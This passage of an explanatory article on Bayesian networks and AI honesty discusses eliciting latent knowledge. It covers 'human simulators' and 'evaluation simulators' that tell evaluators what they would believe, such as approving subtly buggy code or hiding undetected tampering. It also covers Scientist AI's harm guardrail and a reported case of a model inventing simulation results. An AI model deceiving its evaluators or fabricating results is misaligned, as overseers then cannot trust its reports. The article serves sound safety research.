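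Developers could also penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain an entire model of human thinking, while a direct translator needs only a definition for each concept. But those definitions may become more complicated as the AI's network grows, while the model of human thinking stays the same size, so the penalty could favour the human simulator if the network is large enough. Christiano and colleagues found penalties on computing time more promising, but couldn't show that they would always work.

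In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, but describes how each main family of proposals could fail. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera, as a direct translator's would. A bad reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random among stories that fit the video.

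Real AI systems are not Bayesian networks. Christiano and colleagues agree that a trained system will be messier, mixing shortcuts with several kinds of reasoning. But they want a training method that works however the AI thinks, so one plausible failure is enough to reject a method. They also expect real systems to do something like Bayesian network inference some of the time, and think it would be strange for a method to work on a messy system but fail on a tidy one. These are good reasons to use the test case as a hurdle for proposed solutions, but they don't establish how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

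### The impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with added variables for an agent's decisions and for utilities, which score the results. Here the decision is an answer to a question about a variable Y, and the utility is the mark an evaluator gives that answer.

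An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of Y. It is honest if it is the value that the agent's own model makes most probable:

P(Y = answer | observations) ≥ P(Y = y | observations) for every value y.

If the lung-cancer network were the agent's model, "no cancer" would be the honest answer for the breathless smoker with a positive X-ray, because its probability is 76%. If the patient did have cancer, that answer would be honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues show that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, which makes it tempting to train for honesty by rewarding correct answers.

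Their main theorem assumes that:

- the agent's model has the same variables as the real world, and each question refers to exactly one of them;
- the evaluator marks answers according to its own best guess, using only what it can observe;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, but would make some under other conditions;
- the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally under all the training conditions.

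Training may then produce an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest one. Friedl and colleagues call the first kind of agent an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human. For example, an engineer might correctly label every piece of code in the training set as working or faulty, but the trained agent could still approve code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

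A companion theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training, such as an engineer who always overlooks the same kind of bug. Every optimal agent is then an evaluation simulator, because copying the evaluator's mistakes scores higher than answering honestly.

The main result follows quickly from its assumptions, since the honest agent and the simulator get the same marks and nothing else in the training method favors either one. But the first assumption makes the result more worrying than the diamond example, because it means training can fail to produce honesty even when people and the AI share all their concepts.

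The last assumption leaves the most room for a solution. The theorem covers training methods that judge an agent only by its behaviour. A method that examined the agent's internal computations might be able to distinguish an honest agent from a simulator, and Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work. A penalty on complexity or computing time would also make the method favour one over the other, though it might favour the simulator. The theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely this is, so a method that produced an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with it.

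### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI, a system whose latent variables have names from the start. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

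In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the Predictor's design and argue that it would be safe. The Predictor would be a neural network whose training target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability of each statement given the training data, averaged over many possible causal models of the world.

Before training, another program would record direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer code as facts, and almost everything else as statements that somebody made. A post claiming that smoking is harmless would become "this person wrote on this date that smoking is harmless", which is true even though the claim is false.

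Whenever the Predictor has to explain why someone wrote that smoking is harmless, it must include "smoking is harmless" among the possible explanations, along with others such as the writer's motives. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, which in a Bayesian network can be an unobserved parent of many records of people asserting or denying it. Users can then ask about the claim instead of asking what people would say about it.

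A component called the Explainer generates statements that might be relevant to a question. A second component, the Predictor, estimates how probable these statements are and uses them to compute its answer, so users can inspect the statements as steps in its reasoning.

The other main rule is that training must not reward the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Otherwise it might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the risk of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

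The guardrail would fail if the Predictor underestimated the harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious catastrophe would require many such errors that fit together, and that few possible Predictors would make them. Their theorem groups Predictors by how well they score in training and states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

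The proof takes only a few lines, so the case for safety depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. Tests could show that R is too large but couldn't prove that it is small.

To illustrate why R might be tiny, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This illustration depends on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume. If a single misunderstanding, present in 1% of Predictors, caused all 10,000 errors, the chance would be 1%. A human simulator has this kind of flaw, because it underestimates the harm every time a person would be fooled.

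Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.) Scientist AI's training target is a posterior probability, while theirs is an evaluator's approval. But nobody observes the truth of most latent claims, so the prior and the rest of the data have to ensure that the Predictor interprets those claims correctly.

The Predictor would also have difficulty learning which variables cause which, because it would run no experiments during training. From patient records alone, it couldn't distinguish smoking → cancer → X-ray from the reverse chain. The design partly addresses this by ruling out causes that come after their effects, and the data can include experiments that other people have run. Some directions would remain undetermined, such as whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or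 the other way round.

Requiring honesty may also not be enough. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues, warned that a system required only to say what it believes might acquire convenient false beliefs or fail to check its facts. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) attributes these risks to too simple a definition of honesty, but finds that honest training raises questions about alignment and safety even under a stricter one. The Scientist AI paper accepts that a system can be honest and still be mistaken. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor.

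The proposal is also still mostly theoretical. The safety paper lists what the data-sorting program must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

### Does a name fix the meaning?

In an ordinary Bayesian network, the labels do not affect the calculation. Renaming "cancer" as "pneumonia" would leave every probability the same. In Scientist AI, the text of a statement is the Predictor's input, so changing the words can change the answer. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) contrasted this with the usual approach, in which a variable gets its meaning from labelled examples. A system that has learned how words combine should be able to interpret statements it has never seen.

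Bengio and colleagues argue that the rest of the data would keep those interpretations accurate. "The diamond is in the vault" has to agree with its paraphrases and translations, conflict with "the vault is empty", and help explain measurements and reports. A variable with a different hidden meaning should explain all this less simply, so training should discourage it.

The human simulator is a hard case for this argument. Suppose the Predictor treated "the diamond is in the vault" as meaning "people who saw this evidence would conclude that the diamond is in the vault". Checking its answers against paraphrases and contradictions would rarely expose the error, because people's conclusions are mostly consistent too. Records of thefts discovered later might expose it, because a theft explains why the diamond turned up in another country and the guards' earlier belief does not. The argument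 is therefore reasonable for deceptions that leave traces in the data, but much weaker for tampering that nobody ever discovers, which is the case that worried Christiano and colleagues.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's skill with language doesn't guarantee that its words carry their intended meaning, and that the network might contain information it can't express in words. They want the Predictor to treat any ambiguity as uncertainty, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This would help if the Predictor gave some weight to the correct reading, but not if it had confidently settled on the wrong one. When asked after the 2025 talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio answered that the meanings of latent variables might drift, and could not completely rule this out.

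The safety paper proposes testing for such problems by comparing the Predictor's answers to "X is true" and "someone said X", and by checking that its answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased or translated. These tests could catch a Predictor that confuses facts with reports. To catch a human simulator, testers would need cases where they know the truth but an observer would be fooled. They could stage such cases, but only with tricks that people can devise.

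## Combining Bayesian networks with language models

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can build a Bayesian network whose variables have names from the start. They can also extract findings from a doctor's notes, attempt the inference themselves, or put the result into words.

### Drawing the graph

In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested PromptBN, which asks a language model for a whole graph in one request. The request gives each variable's name, description and distribution. The model has to return the graph both as a list of every variable's parents and as a list of arrows. A program checks that the two lists agree and contain no cycles, and repeats the request if either check fails.

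When data are available, a companion method called ReActBN tries to improve the graph. A program makes every possible change to a single arrow and scores the results with the Bayesian information criterion:

score = ln P(records | graph, best-fitting tables) − (k / 2) × ln N,

where k is the count of numbers the tables need and N is the number of records. The subtraction penalises extra arrows. The language model then picks one of the top-scoring changes and gives its reasons, or stops.

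Zhang and colleagues counted how many links someone would have to add, remove or redirect to reach the published graph, ignoring differences between Markov equivalent graphs. For comparison, they ran hill climbing, a standard method that uses only data.

| Network | Arrows | Errors: PromptBN, no data | Errors: hill climbing, 100 records | Errors: ReActBN, 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
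| Asia | 8 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Child | 25 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Insurance | 52 | 35.6 | 54.0 | 40.2 |
| Alarm | 46 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 35.4 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 75.0 |

A graph with no arrows would make one error for each arrow in the published graph. Compared with that empty graph, the language model did very well on the lung-cancer network, where hill climbing was unlikely to do well because 100 simulated patients include only about one with cancer. But PromptBN barely beat the empty graph on Alarm, a network for monitoring patients, and all three methods did worse than the empty graph on Hailfinder, a weather network. Data didn't always help, since ReActBN made errors on Asia that PromptBN had avoided.

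These results come from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. PromptBN's errors on Alarm fell to 14.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may do better.

The good scores on small networks may partly reflect memory, because the lung-cancer and Asia networks are textbook examples. Babakov and colleagues, who had several simulated experts propose the arrows, even printed the lung-cancer graph in *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models* (2024). To test for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues gave the model only the variables' names. Errors on Hailfinder rose from 76.8 to 118.7, and they concluded that the model normally reasons from the descriptions. That result is little evidence about the small networks, where the model still produced almost perfect graphs from the names alone. It could have done so from memory or from ordinary medical knowledge.

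Three recently published networks are a better test. PromptBN made fewer errors than the best data-only method for each network in only one case, with 15.6 errors against 30.8. It made more errors on the other two, with 15.2 against 13.0 and 45.0 against 29.0.

### Filling in the tables

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave language models the graphs of 80 published networks and asked for the probabilities in every row of every table. Asking about each value separately, then scaling the answers to add up to 1, usually worked best. GPT-4o and the other models without extended reasoning came closer to the published tables than a uniform guess, which makes every value equally likely. A uniform guess is easy to beat, since it would give every smoker in the lung-cancer network a 50% risk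 of cancer. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

A language model can also give the wrong probability even when it has accurate information about the subject. Nafar and colleagues suggest that a medical expert might put a smoker's lifetime risk of cancer at about 20%, but the lung-cancer network uses 3% or 5% and doesn't specify a period.

The estimates are more useful as a starting point that data can correct. Nafar and colleagues treat the language model's probability q for a value as if it came from α imaginary records:

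p = (α × q + number of real records with that value) / (α + number of real records).

Suppose a language model guesses that the X-ray's false-alarm rate is 10%, and a hospital has records of 20 people without cancer, 5 of whom had positive X-rays. With α = 10, the estimate is (10 × 0.10 + 5) / (10 + 20) = 20%. Using the guessed rate of 10% instead would have made the breathless smoker's probability of cancer 39% rather than 24%.

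Across the 80 networks, combining GPT-4o's estimates with three records per network produced better tables than using 30 records alone. With 10,000 records, tables based only on the data were best. Nafar and colleagues warn that beating a uniform guess doesn't make the estimates fit for safety-critical use.

*Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (Rahul and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a method in which people design the graph and a language model helps fill in the probability tables. The paper's example, about customers' willingness to consult an Ayurvedic doctor, needs 99 numbers for these tables. The language model answers as a panel of invented personas, and a program discards the extreme answers and averages the rest. Users can overwrite any row that looks implausible. The program then simulates customers from the tables and re-estimates the tables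 from the simulation, which can't add any information about real customers.

### Turning text into findings

Suppose a radiologist writes "possible shadow on the left lung", and a language model reads this as a positive X-ray with 80% confidence. A program could enter "positive" as a certain finding, which researchers call hard evidence. The alternative is virtual evidence, which Pearl introduced for uncertain observations. The program adds a child to the X-ray variable to represent the radiologist's words. It treats the words as a certain finding, with a probability of 0.8 if the X-ray is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. Then

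P(words | cancer) = 0.90 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(words | no cancer) = 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.32.

The likelihood ratio is 0.74 / 0.32 = 2.3, about half the ratio of 4.5 for a definite positive. For a breathless smoker, the words raise the probability of cancer from 6.7% to 14.2%, whereas hard evidence would raise it to 24.4%. A clinic that orders biopsies when the probability exceeds 20% would order one only if its program used hard evidence. The network also lowers the probability of a positive X-ray to 57%, from the language model's 80%, because only a quarter of breathless smokers have positive X-rays.

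*New Advances and Theoretical Insights into EDML* (2012) explains that only the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2 affects the answer, so 0.4 and 0.1 would give the same result. A ratio of 1 to 0 has the same effect as hard evidence, and equal numbers have no effect.

The calculation assumes that the 80% measures how well the words fit a positive X-ray. If the language model has already allowed for how rare positive X-rays are, the network counts the base rate twice. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) distinguishes virtual evidence from soft evidence, which specifies the variable's probability after the observation. Setting the probability of a positive X-ray to 80% would give 0.8 × 24.4% + 0.2 × 0.9% = 19.7%. The same "80% confident" can therefore lead to an answer of 14.2% or 19.7%, and a program's designer has to decide which interpretation is right.

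Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes a "Glassbox" design that places a Bayesian network between a language model and a decision. Leonelli prefers virtual evidence because it lets other findings outweigh an overconfident reading by the language model, whereas hard evidence passes the model's mistakes straight into the network. In a hypothetical benefits case, the language model finds evidence in an applicant's file of unemployment, but also hints of regular income. The network flags the conflict, and the program prompts the model to reread the evidence about income. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to derive proper likelihoods from a language model's internal scores.

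*Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (Rabaey, Tench and colleagues, 2025) applies virtual evidence to simulated patient records. In one example, a text classifier gives breathlessness a probability of 63% from a note that never uses the word. The patient has asthma and pneumonia, so the network raises the probability to 78%. Another component, trained to weigh the classifier against the network, raises it to 89%. This component made the probabilities match outcomes more closely, especially when notes left something out, but a reader has to accept a final figure higher than both of the figures it combines.

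In *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026), a language model talks with the patient while a Bayesian program makes the diagnosis. The language model converts each reply into a value and one of five confidence labels. The program then updates the probability of each disease, chooses the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, and makes a diagnosis only above a set threshold. With the small GPT-5.4-nano as its language model, MoBayes correctly diagnosed 78% of 50 simulated patients, compared with 60% each for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone.

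That comparison gives the hybrid an advantage, because its tables came from about a million records in the same synthetic dataset as the test patients. When a language model supplied the tables instead, the hybrid only matched the larger model on the cases where it gave a diagnosis, though at about a tenth of the price per token. The hybrid also can't diagnose a disease missing from its tables, or use anything a patient mentions that doesn't answer the current question.

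### Doing the inference

A language model could estimate the posterior probability itself, without a network. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using invented protein classes so that models couldn't rely on memory. The prompt gave the prior and all the other probabilities needed for an exact answer.

Five language models soon drifted from the correct posterior when they answered without reasoning through the problem first. When they used their probabilities to choose experiments, they ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a program using Bayes' rule did. With reasoning switched on, the three models that offered it came very close to the correct posterior, and their remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

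In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but couldn't run one and made up the results. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the reference program.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' forecasts were consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes shouldn't add up to more than 1. Someone who priced bets on them at 0.6 and 0.5 would pay 1.10 for bets that return at most 1. When the models answered related questions in separate chats, they usually broke such rules more than half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases when it answered the questions in a single chat. A Bayesian network's probabilities are always consistent in this way, but they can still be wrong if the numbers used to build it are wrong.

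A language model can also make a poor decision despite having a good probability. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a probability and, separately, for a choice with stated costs. GPT-5.5 with moderate reasoning was perfect on the simplest problems. Without reasoning, it chose the action that matched the probability only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the prompt supplied that probability. A clinic would therefore be safer applying its biopsy threshold in ordinary code than asking the model to decide.

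In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 language models on the kind of common-effect questions where people explain away too little. Most models explained away more strongly than the 48 students in the human baseline, and most treated the causes as independent when the effect was unknown, as the graph requires. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, but asking them to reason step by step largely restored it.

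Stronger explaining away is not necessarily more accurate here, because the questions didn't specify how common or how powerful the causes were. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If either cause always produces the effect and nothing else can, then learning that the other cause is present rather than absent lowers a cause's probability from 100% to 50%. If each cause has a strength of only 0.5 and the leak is 0.3, the probability falls from 68% to 56%, a drop of 12 points, which is close to the students' average of about 10. Dettki and colleagues found that most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient, while people gave more weight to unmentioned causes, which is often the better assumption in medicine.

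### Putting the result into words

In the last step of Leonelli's design, a language model turns the network's output into prose, but Leonelli reports no test of this step. Research on how language models explain their own answers gives reason for caution. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed details in medical questions to find out which ones affected a model's answers. The model's explanations were sometimes misleading about which evidence had mattered.

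A network's explanation is easier to check, because a program can compute what each finding contributed. It would be wrong to write that the breathless smoker's result is "mainly due to smoking", since the X-ray has a weight of 1.50 and smoking only 1.03. Nicoletti and colleagues designed the language BayesL to compute probabilities and verify general properties of a network. Someone could translate a sentence such as "air quality would not change the decision" into a formal property and test it, though the translation might be wrong.

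*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. For the breathless smoker, readers could estimate the probability of cancer if the X-ray had been negative, which is 0.9% according to the network. The explanation would fail the test if readers who had it came no closer to that figure than readers who had seen only "24%".

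Both tests could miss a language model that writes from general medical knowledge instead of the network, because the lung-cancer network mostly agrees with that knowledge. An experimenter could detect this by changing the network's tables so that positive X-rays are more common in people without cancer than in people with it. A faithful text would then have to describe a positive X-ray as evidence against cancer.

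### How transparent the combination is

Leonelli argues that people can challenge decisions made with a network, since a refused applicant could dispute the evidence for a particular variable. This holds for the calculation, because anyone with the tables and the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2 can check the 14.2%. But they can't trace in the same way why a language model was 80% confident about the radiologist's phrase, omitted old lung scars or guessed a false-alarm rate of 10%. Scientist AI has a similar problem, because a neural network would supply the probabilities of its readable statements.

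People can still judge these choices without knowing where they came from. A radiologist can reject a 10% false-alarm rate from a language model as easily as one from a colleague. This is an advantage over using a language model alone, but only if someone checks the choices. Rahul and Chowdhury's users can review all 99 numbers before the network is in use. In *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a language model generates the relevant factors for each new scenario, groups them under latent variables and supplies the numbers. Reviewing all that for every scenario would defeat the purpose of automating it.

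ANCHOR's numbers can also mislead a careful reader, because a clearly labeled entry can hold a different probability from the one its label describes. ANCHOR prompts the language model for the probability of an outcome given a factor, then enters the answer as the probability of the factor given a latent variable. In the lung-cancer network, a comparable swap would put 5%, the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray, where the table needs 90%, the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer.

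In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) has a language model write many probabilistic models of the same problem and takes a weighted average of their answers. This protects against relying on one bad model, but leaves the user with no single graph to inspect.

If a language model already knows the case when it chooses variables and probabilities, it could select ones that support a conclusion it has already reached. Leonelli's design avoids this by having human experts and institutions specify the network in advance, though the language model can still misread the file. Leonelli warns that a badly specified network produces coherent but wrong reasoning, which may seem more authoritative than a bare answer because it looks auditable. An auditor would need to compare the network's probability tables with real records, and a sample of the language model's readings with the original documents.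 Both checks take far longer than rechecking the arithmetic.
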